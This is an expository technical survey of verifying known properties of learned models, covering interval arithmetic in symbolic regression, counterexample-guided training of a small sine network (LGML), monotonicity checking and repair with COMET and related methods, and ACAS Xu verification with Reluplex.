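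Two other methods avoid the solver. Interval arithmetic calculates limits on a formula's output, and sampling tries the formula at chosen points. They differ in what an auditor could conclude from them:

| Check | Does a pass prove the property? | Does a failure give a counterexample? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | Yes | Yes | White-box |
| Interval arithmetic | Yes | No | White-box |
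| Sampled points | No | Yes | Black-box |

*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each input with its range and computes a range that must contain the output. If x₁ lies between a and b, and x₂ between c and d, then x₁ + x₂ lies between a + c and b + d. To check monotonicity, the paper applies the same method to the derivative, the rate at which the output changes with one input. The derivative of the gravity law with respect to m₁ is Gm₂/r². If m₂ and r both lie between 1 and 20, this derivative lies between G/400 and 20G. That whole range is positive, which proves that the force rises with m₁.

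The calculated range can be much too wide, because the method treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. For x − x, with x between a and b, it gives the range from a − b to b − a, although the answer is always 0.

Interval arithmetic can reject a correct law. Suppose two parallel resistors each have between 1 and 20 ohms, and we want to check that their total resistance never exceeds 20 ohms. In r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂), the numerator lies between 1 and 400 and the denominator between 2 and 40. Interval arithmetic therefore allows totals of up to 400/2 = 200 ohms, and the check fails. The same law written as 1/(1/r₁ + 1/r₂) passes, because each variable appears only once and the method gives the exact range, from 0.5 to 10 ohms. An auditor could report a pass as a proof, but after a failure would still have to look for an actual input that breaks the property.

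Kronberger and colleagues tested the method on 42 datasets, four of them from real measurements. With the constraints, their programs usually found formulas with the required properties, and these formulas behaved more sensibly outside the range of the data. But the constraints did not improve accuracy on the test data, although the researchers had hoped they would. Without them, ordinary genetic programming was more accurate on 27 of the datasets, and a version that also tunes the constants was more accurate on 32. The researchers could not determine why. One possibility is that the programs wrongly rejected good formulas, since they gave every rejected formula the worst possible score. The constraints also made both programs about five times slower, and the method doesn't support symmetry constraints.

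Sampling works with any function and any property that a program can calculate. Kubalík and colleagues used it to model an electromagnet's force on an iron ball. Their measurements covered only the middle 5.4 cm of a 15 cm range, and the constraints described how the force behaves over the rest. Adding the constraints raised the number of runs that gave an acceptable formula from 0 to 27 out of 50. In a second problem, about air pressure in a tank, the number rose from 13 to 49.

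These samples were random, and a solver's counterexamples might guide a search better. Błądek reports that they do in searches for programs that handle whole numbers and text, but this may not carry over to formulas fitted to measurements.

### Language models that propose equations

In newer systems, a language model proposes the formulas. In *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model writes equations as short programs, and an optimizer then fits the constants. A separate program, the constraint checker, tests each equation against the known properties. For *E. coli* growth, these include zero growth when there are no bacteria, zero growth at lethal temperatures, and a single peak in growth as the temperature changes.

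A language model also helps to write the checker. It suggests properties, human experts compare them with the data and choose which to keep, and the model turns those into code. The code can be weaker than the property. For example, growth must be zero when there are no bacteria, but the example checker in the paper rejects only growth rates above 0.000001 in that case, so it would accept a large negative rate. An auditor should therefore test the checker too, for instance with formulas known to break each property.

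The penalty for breaking a property starts at zero and increases during the search. Equations that satisfy every property score between 0.4 and 1.6, depending on their fit. Halfway through the search, the penalty is only about 11% of its final strength, so an equation that breaks a property but has the best fit in its group still scores about 1.28. By the end, every equation that breaks a property scores −1.2.

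The system can also prompt the language model to repair an equation. The prompt includes the failed equation, the reason it failed, a suggested fix and any earlier failed attempts. LGGA turns a violation into a data point, and Błądek and Krawiec turn it into a test, whereas this system gives the language model an explanation, so the model can change the part of the equation that caused the violation.

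Xiao and colleagues tested the system on five problems using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They report that it had lower errors than any other method they tried, both within and outside the range of the training data, although they took the best of several runs for each method. Adding the checker and the growing penalty to two other symbolic regression programs also reduced their errors outside the training range. This suggests that the known properties are useful whether or not a language model proposes the equations.

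One experiment supports Fox and colleagues' finding that a search does badly if it rejects every formula that breaks a property. When Xiao and colleagues discarded such formulas on the bacteria problem instead of penalising them, the error within the training range stayed at about 0.0013, but the error outside that range rose from 0.0016 to 0.30. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average.

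Four of the five problems have a known law. The system recovered one of these laws almost exactly, but on a chemical reaction problem it returned a quite different equation. The true law is a ratio of polynomials in the concentration, while the system's equation raises the concentration to an exponent that itself contains several powers. The system's equation still fits the data closely and, according to the researchers, behaves correctly near equilibrium. The known properties narrowed the search but were not enough to identify the law.

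A full run tries 10,000 equations, takes about ten hours, and costs about $4.70 for the language model. An audit would need only the checker, which works from inputs and outputs, so an auditor could apply it to a neural network without seeing the weights.

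## The sine function: the loop applied to a very small neural network

The searches described so far produced formulas short enough for a person to read. In *LGML* (Logic Guided Machine Learning), Scott, Panju and Ganesh ran the loop with a neural network as the learner. Their method also accepts symbolic regression programs, but in their main experiment they taught a network the sine function. The network had one input, one output and two hidden layers of three units each, for a total of 22 constants.

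### From an identity to a query

The known property is sin²(x) + cos²(x) = 1. The network has no output for the cosine, but the cosine is the derivative of the sine, so a correct network f must satisfy

f(x)² + f′(x)² = 1.

The derivative of a network is another formula in the same weights, so a solver can work with both terms. No trained network will satisfy the equation exactly, so the query includes a tolerance ε:

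Is there an x such that |f(x)² + f′(x)² − 1| > ε?

In each round, LGML trains the network until it fits every data point almost perfectly. The solver then looks for the input with the largest violation, a label oracle supplies the true sine of that input, and the new point joins the training data. The loop ends when the solver proves that the violation never exceeds a small target, ρ. LGGA later removed the need for an oracle by generating new points from existing ones.

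The solver needs the network's weights. An auditor without them could estimate f′(x) from two nearby outputs, as (f(x + r) − f(x − r))/(2r). *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) explains that r must not be too large, because the slope changes between the two points, or too small, because the division magnifies rounding errors. For the sine, the auditor can avoid derivatives. Since cos(x) = sin(x + π/2), a correct network also satisfies f(x)² + f(x + π/2)² = 1, which takes two queries to check at each x. Either method can find violations but can't prove there are none.

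### Finding the strongest counterexample

To find the largest violation, LGML puts the query to the solver repeatedly with different values of ε. Suppose that ρ is 0.01 and the largest violation is 0.29, which nobody knows yet:

1. The solver finds violations larger than 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16, and LGML doubles ε each time.
2. At 0.32, the solver proves that no input has a larger violation. The largest violation must therefore lie between 0.16 and 0.32.
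3. LGML tries the midpoint, 0.24, and the solver finds a larger violation. It finds another at 0.28, but at 0.30 it proves that there is none.

After nine queries, LGML has found an input that breaks the property by more than 0.28 and proved that no input breaks it by more than 0.30. Further halving narrows the gap. The doubling starts only after the solver has found a violation, so Scott and colleagues' statement that it continues until the solver finds one must be a slip.

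The truth error in LGGA is only a lower bound on the worst violation, while the last proof in LGML's search gives an upper bound on the violation for every input in the range. An audit report could use both numbers.

In training, the strongest counterexample is less clearly the best choice. A small ripple in the output can make the slope badly wrong where the output is nearly right, so a label there does little to improve the network. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) describes a program synthesizer that benefits from how its counterexamples are chosen. Because it is guaranteed to receive the smallest counterexample, it can rule out every program that would have had a smaller one. LGML's network receives only a labelled point, so it can't use the solver's selection rule in this way.

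### What the 16-bit proof covers

Scott and colleagues had the solver, CVC4, model the network in 16-bit arithmetic. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, and rounding errors build up from layer to layer, so a proof with a tolerance much smaller than 0.001 is unrealistic. The proof also applies only to the 16-bit version of the network. A 32-bit version with the same weights rounds differently and accepts inputs that lie between the 16-bit ones, so its largest violation could be slightly different.

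The 16-bit format contains only about 63,000 finite numbers. If the input is also a 16-bit number, a program could prove the same limit without a solver by calculating the violation at every possible input. Three inputs would have about 250 trillion combinations, and a solver would then have an advantage. The sine experiment is too small to show whether the solver could handle such a network. Ashok and colleagues, who include all three creators of LGML, list the difficulty of the solver's problems as a drawback.

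Interval arithmetic avoids the dependence on one number format. Howard and colleagues used it on a physics-informed neural network, which is trained to satisfy a differential equation. Their network had 97 constants, and its equation was −u″(x) = π² sin(πx) between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends. The solution is sin(πx). Training enforced the equation at 50 points, where the typical violation was about 0.019. They then divided the range into 10,000 short intervals and calculated lower and upper limits on the violation in each, rounding the lower limits down and the upper limits up. This proved that the violation is at most 0.077 anywhere in the range.

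That limit is about four times the typical violation at the training points, although the limit is a maximum and the typical violation is an average. The largest violations were at 0 and 1, just beyond the outermost training points. Howard and colleagues chose a single hidden layer because the calculated ranges widen with each layer. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023) gives a method for bounding the derivatives of any fully connected network, and *TorchLean* (2026) sets out the same kind of certificate for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

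### 32 points against 100,000

After 30 rounds, LGML had 32 training points, and the network's root-mean-square error on 10,000 test points was 0.037. For comparison, a model that always outputs zero has an error of about 0.71 over a full wave. Scott and colleagues also trained a network without LGML on larger and larger datasets, and even with 100,000 points its error was higher than that of the LGML network.

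This is weak evidence that LGML needs thousands of times less data. If 100,000 points cover the test range, they leave almost no doubt about the shape of a sine wave, so a network that still does worse probably has too few units or was poorly trained, which more data would not fix. LGML requires its network to fit every point almost perfectly, but Scott and colleagues do not say whether the ordinary network had to meet the same standard or was the same size.

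Even a fair comparison with random data wouldn't show why LGML did better. At a counterexample, the property relates f(x) to f′(x) but doesn't determine f(x), so the correct value comes from the oracle. The property therefore affects only which points the oracle labels, and perhaps any sensible way of choosing them would work just as well.

Active learning means choosing the data that will teach a model the most. *Active Learning in Genetic Programming* (2023) distinguishes three approaches: choosing from a fixed pool, choosing from a stream, and constructing new inputs to label. LGML uses the third. Active learning can also work without a known property. For example, one method in *Constraining the Parameters of High-Dimensional Models with Active Learning* (2019) trains a committee of models and requests labels where their predictions differ most. The paper's strategies used the oracle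 up to seven times more efficiently than random sampling did.

Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023) tested a committee and known properties separately in *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*. Their program recovered a test equation from fewer points when a committee of candidate formulas chose the points than when they were chosen at random. They also tried four properties of gravity as penalties, with randomly chosen data. The property that the force grows without limit as the distance shrinks raised the success rate by about 10%, while the other three lowered it. These results show that committees and known properties can have quite different effects, but they don't settle the matter for LGML, which uses its property to choose points rather than as a penalty.

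An even grid may also work better than random points. Leiteritz and Pflüger (2021), in *How to Avoid Trivial Solutions in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the motion of a weight on a spring, which follows a sine-shaped curve. They gave each network the starting position and speed and enforced the same equation of motion at chosen times. With about 20 evenly spaced times, almost all of the 30 runs succeeded, while most runs with random times failed.

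An experimenter could separate the effects in LGML by changing only the rule for choosing the next point, while keeping the network, starting points, training procedure and number of labels (32) the same. Each rule would need many runs because training results vary.

| Rule for choosing the next point | What it would mean if this did as well as LGML |
|---|---|
| At random | The choice of points makes little difference |
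| On an even grid | Good coverage of the range is enough |
| Where a committee of networks disagrees most | Informative points help, but the property isn't needed to find them |
| The first counterexample the solver finds | The property helps, but finding the strongest counterexample doesn't |

Ashok and colleagues tried a related comparison for LGGA. They generated new data points from every known property at the start, without waiting for a formula to fail, and report far worse results than with an LGGA dataset of the same size. They give no figures, but the result suggests that waiting for failures can help select useful points.

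### Other functions that pass

Suppose now that a finished network passes perfectly, with a violation of zero everywhere. It still need not be the sine. For any constant c, the derivative of sin(x + c) is cos(x + c), and

sin²(x + c) + cos²(x + c) = 1.

The constants 1 and −1 pass too, because their derivative is zero and their square is 1. To see where these solutions come from, differentiate f² + f′² = 1:

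2f′(f + f″) = 0.

At each point, either f′ = 0 or f″ = −f. If f′ = 0 throughout an interval, f is constant there, and the original equation requires it to be 1 or −1. If f″ = −f throughout, f is a sine wave, and the original equation fixes its amplitude at 1 but allows any shift c.

A function can switch between the two types. MathWorks' *My Favorite ODE* (2016) shows a solution to this equation that follows sin(x) until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The sine and the constant have the same value and slope at that point, so the switch causes no violation.

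The table compares some functions over one full wave, from 0 to 2π. The error is the root-mean-square difference from sin(x).

| Function | Largest violation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| sin(x) | 0 | 0 |
| cos(x) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.22 |
| −sin(x) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 sin(x) | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| sin(x) + 0.01 sin(100x) | 3 | 0.007 |

An auditor who relied on this property would pass −sin(x), which has the wrong sign everywhere, and would rate the last function worst, even though it is within 0.01 of the sine at every input. That rating would be right if the user needed accurate slopes but misleading if the user needed only accurate values.

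The property is particularly hard to satisfy for networks whose units turn negative numbers into zero. Such a network's output consists of straight segments. On a sloping segment, f changes while f′ stays the same, so f² + f′² can't remain equal to 1. Such a network satisfies the property exactly only if it always outputs 1 or always outputs −1. Scott and colleagues do not specify which kind of unit they used.

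In practice, networks sometimes end up at unwanted constants. When Leiteritz and Pflüger enforced the equation for a spring at too few random times, the predicted motion often died away to zero, which also satisfies the equation. In *Stabilizing PINNs*, Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025) trained networks on four other systems, and every failed run ended at a constant that satisfied the equation but was not the true solution. These networks had been given the correct starting values, so they had to break the equation somewhere on the way to the constant. Leiteritz and Pflüger saw the violation peak there, between the times at which training enforced the equation. A proof over the whole range would detect such a peak.

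### A property that identifies the sine

LGML's labels rule out most of the wrong functions during training. An auditor who chooses a better property can do the same with very few known values. The equation f″ = −f excludes the constants 1 and −1 but allows zero and waves of any height. Adding f(0) = 0 and f′(0) = 1 leaves only sin(x).

With this version, a limit on the violation also limits the error. Suppose that the two starting values are exact and that a solver or interval arithmetic has proved |f″(x) + f(x)| ≤ ε from 0 to 2π. Write e(x) = f(x) − sin(x) for the error and r(x) = f″(x) + f(x) for the violation with its sign. Then e″ + e = r, with e(0) = e′(0) = 0, and the solution is

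e(x) = ∫₀ˣ sin(x − s) r(s) ds.

Since |r| is at most ε and the area under |sin| over a full wave is 4, the error is at most 4ε. Proving that the violation is at most 0.01 everywhere would guarantee that the network stays within 0.04 of the sine throughout the wave. This guarantee would require no labels beyond the starting values.

Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, prove limits of this sort for more difficult equations, whose solutions may have no known formula. Each equation gives the solution's slope, u′, in terms of time and u. Tanaka and Yatabe train one network to predict the solution and two more to produce curves just below and just above it. They then use interval arithmetic to check that the lower curve starts no higher than the true starting value and that its slope never exceeds the slope the equation gives at the same point. The upper curve must meet the opposite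 conditions. If both curves pass, the true solution lies between them, and the gap between them limits the prediction's error. The proof doesn't depend on how the networks were trained, but it requires the correct starting value.

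## House prices and fuel economy: feeding monotonicity violations back into a network

LGML could obtain the true sine at every counterexample, but most data about people and products come with no such oracle. Nobody can find out what a particular house would have sold for with one more room, although most buyers would agree that it should not have sold for less. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) works with data of this kind. It presents COMET, a tool that searches an ordinary neural network for violations of monotonicity. COMET can then correct each output before the user sees it, or retrain the network on the violations.

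### Violating pairs and envelopes

Suppose the predicted price f should never fall as the number of rooms rises. A counterexample is a pair of houses, x and x′, that are identical except that x′ has more rooms, and for which f(x) > f(x′). If a feature should lower the output, as a car's weight should lower its fuel economy, the inequality is reversed.

In the made-up example below, four houses differ only in their number of rooms. Prices are in thousands of dollars.

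| Rooms | Network's prediction | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 280 | 280 | 235 |
| 4 | 250 | 280 | 235 |
| 5 | 235 | 280 | 235 |
| 6 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The predictions contain three counterexamples: 3 and 4 rooms, 3 and 5 rooms, and 4 and 5 rooms. The envelopes are two corrected versions of the predictions:

fᵘ(x) = max f(x′) over all x′ ≤ x

fˡ(x) = min f(x′) over all x′ ≥ x

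Here x′ ≤ x means that x′ has no more rooms than x and otherwise matches it. The upper envelope fᵘ therefore gives each house the highest prediction among matching houses with as many rooms or fewer, and the lower envelope fˡ gives it the lowest prediction among those with as many rooms or more.

The upper envelope can't fall as the number of rooms rises, whatever the network predicts. An extra room only adds houses to the set whose maximum is taken, and adding members to a set can't lower its maximum. The same argument works for the lower envelope and the minimum. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better.

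When several features should be monotonic, the search has to vary them together. Suppose that the price should rise with both rooms and bathrooms, and that the network gives these values:

| | 1 bathroom | 2 bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 rooms | 300 | 250 |
| 4 rooms | 250 | 280 |

If COMET searched one feature at a time, it would raise the four-room house with one bathroom to 300 but leave the one with two bathrooms at 280, so a second bathroom would lower the predicted price. A joint search also compares the largest house with the smallest, and raises the largest to 300.

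An auditor who starts from one input and varies its features one at a time can miss violations for the same reason. Removing a room or a bathroom from the largest house lowers the predicted price, as it should, but removing both raises it. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a real case in a network that predicts whether a person will commit another crime. Increasing any of four features, such as the number of earlier convictions, should never lower the predicted risk. For one person in the data, the network behaved correctly when Liu and colleagues varied each feature separately, but it predicted a higher risk when they lowered several together.

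The envelopes can also be used to measure how far the network is from being monotonic. In the first table, the largest violation is 280 − 235 = 45. A monotonic function can't value the three-room house above the five-room one, so it must differ from the network by at least 22.5 at one of them. The average of the two envelopes is monotonic and never differs from the network by more than 22.5. In general, the largest violation is twice the distance from the network to the nearest monotonic function. If the true prices are monotonic, the network is therefore wrong somewhere by at least half the largest violation.

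### How often ordinary networks fail

Sivaraman and colleagues trained ordinary networks on four public datasets, choosing the best of several designs for each. They then counted the test inputs that belonged to at least one counterexample.

| Prediction | Feature that should be monotonic | Test inputs with a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (Auto MPG) | Weight | 6.4% |
| | Engine displacement | 53.0% |
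| | Weight, displacement and horsepower | 54.7% |
| House price (Boston Housing) | Rooms | 7.9% |
| | Crime rate | 16.5% |
| Heart disease | Blood pressure | 74.9% |
| | Cholesterol | 88.0% |
| | Blood pressure and cholesterol | 98.9% |
| Income (Adult) | Capital gain | 1.4% |
| | Working hours | 19.6% |

The two figures for income may be swapped, because another table in the paper lists 1,903 test counterexamples for capital gain and 84 for working hours.

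The 98.9% is less alarming than it sounds, because an input counts if the network breaks the property by any amount between it and any partner in the feature's whole range. In the first example, three of the four houses belong to a counterexample. If the network had changed only its value for the three-room house, from 280 to 310, all four would.

Correcting the violations also made little difference to accuracy. On the heart data, both the network and its envelope classified about 85% of test cases correctly. For fuel economy, the mean squared error was 9.33 for the network and between 9.19 and 9.63 for the envelopes. The networks clearly violated monotonicity, but the percentages don't show by how much.

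Some partners may also be unrealistic. To test displacement, the solver can give a heavy car the smallest engine in the data and leave everything else unchanged. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) describes an extreme case in which two features always add to zero in the training data. Neither feature ever changes alone, so the data contain no evidence about what should happen if one did. A user may still want monotonicity there, but the auditor should decide before the test whether such inputs belong to the property's domain.

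### One input or every input

To build an envelope, COMET holds one input fixed and uses a solver to find the second input that produces the worst monotonicity violation with it. This added only a few seconds to a fuel economy prediction. Finding the worst pair anywhere in the input range took 48 minutes for a single feature, although the network had only three layers of 12 neurons. The wider search is harder because the solver must choose every feature of the car, as well as the second value of the feature being tested.

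If the wider search finds no violation, the network is monotonic in that feature throughout the range, whereas the narrower search can prove only that one input has no violating partner. An auditor could repeat the narrower search for a thousand real cars and report the share with a violation. The solver's answer for each car would be a proof, but the cars would still be only a sample of the possible inputs.

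An auditor without the weights can imitate the narrow search by trying many values of one feature. If the feature takes only whole numbers, such as a person's age, they can try every value and determine whether the model violates monotonicity in that feature for that input.

### Counterexamples without a correct answer

COMET's other method uses the counterexamples for training. In each round, the solver finds the worst counterexample above and below every training point, and COMET adds these to the data before training continues.

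The partners are hard to train on because they have no labels. LGGA could use symmetry to copy a label from one input to another, but monotonicity gives only an inequality between two outputs. Błądek and Krawiec's incomplete tests can store that inequality without a label, but ordinary network training needs a target value.

For numerical predictions, COMET uses the average of the network's outputs as the training label. In the first example, if the four-room house is in the training data, its partners are the houses with three and five rooms. The predictions for three, four and five rooms are 280, 250 and 235, which average 255. COMET gives this label to all three houses, even the one whose sale price is known. If the true prices are 240, 270 and 300, the label is off by 15, 15 and 45. Training on it removes the violation by flattening the predictions, but adds no new information about prices.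 For yes-or-no predictions, COMET gives the partners the same class as the training point.

Retraining reduced the number of test counterexamples by 62% on average across the eleven combinations of features tested. The reductions ranged from 21% to 100%, and only one combination reached 100%. The mean squared error fell in all six tests on fuel economy and house prices. The largest fall was on Boston Housing, from 14.37 to 11.66, when the predicted price had to fall as crime rose. The prices date from the 1970s and are in thousands of dollars, so the typical error fell from about $3,800 to $3,400.

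The squared error fell by 2.7, which is about as much as it varied between the three data splits (2.4 before retraining and 2.9 after). Some of the gain may also come from extra training or smoother labels, because Sivaraman and colleagues compared the retrained network with the original one, not with a network retrained on the same number of other points. When they picked the retrained network with the fewest counterexamples instead of the lowest training error, its envelope had a higher error than the original network's, so removing as many violations as possible was not the best way to improve the predictions.

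Correct labels would not have solved the problem either. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) studied a property much like symmetry: two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, should get the same decision. One method they tested changes the attribute in each training record and keeps the true label, which is correct if the property holds. They checked 100 training records for each network. On average, changing the attribute could change the network's decision for 9.2% of the records before retraining and 3.6% afterwards, though in some cases the share rose. A label affects the network only through the training error, and training can reduce the average error while leaving errors at some points.

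### Penalties instead of labels

Liu and colleagues avoid labels by penalising the network's slope wherever it has the wrong sign. Training minimises

prediction error + λ · average of max(0, −slope)²,

so a rising output costs nothing and a falling one costs more the steeper it is. Their procedure then has three steps:

1. Train the network with λ = 1, measuring the penalty at 1,024 random inputs at a time.
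2. Have a solver calculate the smallest slope anywhere in the input range.
3. Stop if this slope is zero or more. Otherwise, multiply λ by 10 and train again.

COMET's retraining ends after a set number of rounds even if violations remain, whereas Liu and colleagues' procedure ends with a proof that none do. The solver was essential because their original penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero, and they had to adjust it. An auditor should therefore expect small violations in a network trained with such a penalty but never verified.

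The solver took less than four seconds for a network with 100 neurons in its hidden layer. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues split the network into blocks of two layers and check that each block is monotonic. If they all are, so is the whole network. But a network can be monotonic even if some of its blocks fail the check. For example, two successive blocks that each compute −x both fail, but together they compute x, which is increasing. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by training every block to pass. An auditor checking an existing network can't do that, so couldn't treat a failed block as proof that the whole network violates monotonicity.

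The networks were slightly more accurate than those from other methods that guarantee monotonicity. On the crime data, for instance, they were right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the best alternative. A designer can also build monotonicity in from the start. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* limits the slope of a network to between −λ and λ and adds λx to its output. The slope of the sum can't be negative, so there is no need to search for counterexamples.

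### What a repair fixes, and what else it changes

Someone who has already trained or audited a network may want to repair it rather than train a new one. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, count a repair as successful if the violation falls below a threshold and accuracy drops by no more than a set amount. Their method finds the neurons that contribute most to the fault and searches for better weights for them. Accuracy usually drops by less than two percentage points, but the method doesn't prove anything about the repaired network.

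A repair can change many of a network's answers even when lost accuracy is limited. If it corrects 8% of the answers and spoils 10%, accuracy falls by only two points, but 18% of the answers are different, and an earlier audit of other properties may no longer apply. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) instead limits how many weights a repair may change, so that "the rest of the safety case survives". This safeguard is imperfect because one weight in the last layer can affect almost every output. The paper also notes that repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round them, so an auditor should check the rounded network.

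Several recent methods combine a small repair with a proof. ProF, by Ma and colleagues, repairs unequal decisions. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) presents a way to edit weights so that slopes stay within limits. Monotonicity is the case where the lower limit is zero. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) describes ReachECO, which repairs controllers for vehicles. The table compares these methods with the earlier ones.

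| Method | What it certifies | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sivaraman and colleagues, retraining | Nothing | Error fell on both numerical datasets |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, envelope | Monotonicity of every prediction | Little change in error, but slower predictions |
| Liu and colleagues | Monotonicity over the whole input range | Training sets all the weights again |
| Ma and colleagues | Equal decisions for 100 records and their counterparts | Accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points |
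| Tao and Thakur | Slope limits at a finite list of inputs | Output error fell from 0.0017 to 0.000015 in one test |
| Kresse and colleagues | No collision from any state in the starting region | Different action in 8.2% of states |

ProF first retrains the network so that the last layer receives similar inputs for a person and their counterparts. It then calculates bounds on those inputs for each group of counterparts and uses a solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that puts the whole group on the same side of the decision threshold. The proof covers only the 100 records and their counterparts. Across the complete datasets, the repair reduced the share of people who had a counterpart with a different decision from 10.56% to 0.43%.

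Tao and Thakur's guarantee is also limited to the inputs on the list. They trained a network to copy a function whose slope always lies between −x and x, and included the slope in the training error. The network's slope still fell outside these limits at 4.3% of the training inputs. Their edit removed all of these violations in ten seconds, but the network could still break the limits between those inputs.

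*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) uses a margin to cover such gaps. If the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and every input lies within a distance d of some grid point, then an output that stays within its limit by at least Ld at every grid point stays within it everywhere. The method needs only one repair step and no repeated search for counterexamples. But the auditor needs a trustworthy value of L and can't get one from a list of outputs.

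If a repair comes without a proof, the network needs to be searched again for violations, and testing only random inputs may miss them. Ma and colleagues retrained a credit network on records with the applicant's sex changed. The share of random inputs whose decision changed with sex fell from 7.4% to 3.0%. But on the real records the share rose from 2.6% to 4.3%, and one program designed to search for such cases found nearly six times as many as before the retraining.

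ReachECO repairs faults that develop over time. For example, a car may be at a safe distance from the one in front but already going too fast to stop, so correcting the last action before a crash would be too late. The controllers in these experiments divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell. ReachECO calculates every state that the car might reach. If these include a collision, it works backwards until it finds a cell where a different action leads to safety, and changes the action there. The property and a model of the car's motion provide the correct answer that COMET lacked. Outside the changed cells, the repaired controller behaves as before.

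In the cruise-control test, ReachECO changed far less than retraining did. Retraining the same kind of controller until it passed verification changed the action in 97% of states, and retraining an ordinary neural network changed it in 48%. Another repair method, REASSURE, changed only 1.2% of an ordinary network's actions, but that network was safer to begin with. Kresse and colleagues could not certify the REASSURE repair because it adds a small extra network as a patch, and the verifier didn't support the combined design.

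ReachECO's proof depends on the model of the car's motion, and the test systems had only a few variables. Its calculation also includes some states that the car can't reach. One controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated drives but failed certification because the calculation found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO made it pass by changing 39 cells, several of which the simulated car had almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the predicted collision was a state the car can't reach. Without an actual drive that ends in a collision, an auditor would have to report that controller as unproven rather than unsafe.

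## Aircraft advisories and power grids: proving properties from a network's weights

COMET took 48 minutes to find the worst monotonicity violation in a network of 36 neurons. Verification tools have since become much faster, and an auditor who has the weights can now prove some properties of a 300-neuron network in a few seconds. Researchers have long used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, to measure this progress.

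### The collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for the certified computers on an aircraft. Its developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

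The lookup table gives correct answers for its own entries, but the networks must also respond sensibly to every input in between. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests don't prove that it is safe in every case. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a solver for networks of this kind and used it to check ten properties. The table in this section shows seven of them.

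| Situation | Required behaviour | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
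| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network |

The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away, and the property did not account for this. The violation in the last row was a real discrepancy between the network and the table. Simulations had already shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

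The first property alone took about 110 hours of computing, but general-purpose solvers would have done even worse. Katz and colleagues gave several of them eight simpler queries about the networks, with a four-hour limit. Z3, which Błądek and Krawiec used on their formulas, and CVC4, which LGML used on its 22-constant network, solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds.

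### Bounding and splitting

Each neuron in these networks is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero. It is "off" when its output is zero and "on" otherwise. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the network only adds and multiplies by constants, which is easy to analyse. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Today's leading tools avoid trying most of them by calculating bounds on the output.

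The two-neuron resistor network from earlier shows how this works:

f(r₁, r₂) = ½σ(r₁) − ½σ(r₁ − r₂).

Suppose an auditor wants to prove that the output is never negative when both resistances are between 1 and 20 ohms. The tool works as follows:

1. It calculates bounds. The first term lies between 0.5 and 10. Since r₁ − r₂ lies between −19 and 19, the second term subtracts between 0 and 9.5. The output is therefore at least 0.5 − 9.5 = −9, which is too loose to prove the property.
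2. It tries some inputs. Both (1, 1) and (20, 1) give 0.5, so neither is a counterexample.
3. It splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates new bounds for each.
4. It discards every part where the bound proves the property, and splits the others again. It stops when no parts remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

The tool can split either the range of inputs or a neuron. Here, splitting the range of r₁ into 19 one-ohm strips is enough. In the strip from 7 to 8 ohms, for instance, the first term is at least 3.5. The difference r₁ − r₂ is at most 7, so the second term subtracts at most 3.5, and the output can't be negative. The same calculation works for every other strip.

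Splitting on the second neuron gives only two cases. If it is off, the output is ½r₁. If it is on, the output is ½r₁ − ½(r₁ − r₂) = ½r₂. Both outputs are at least 0.5, which proves the property.

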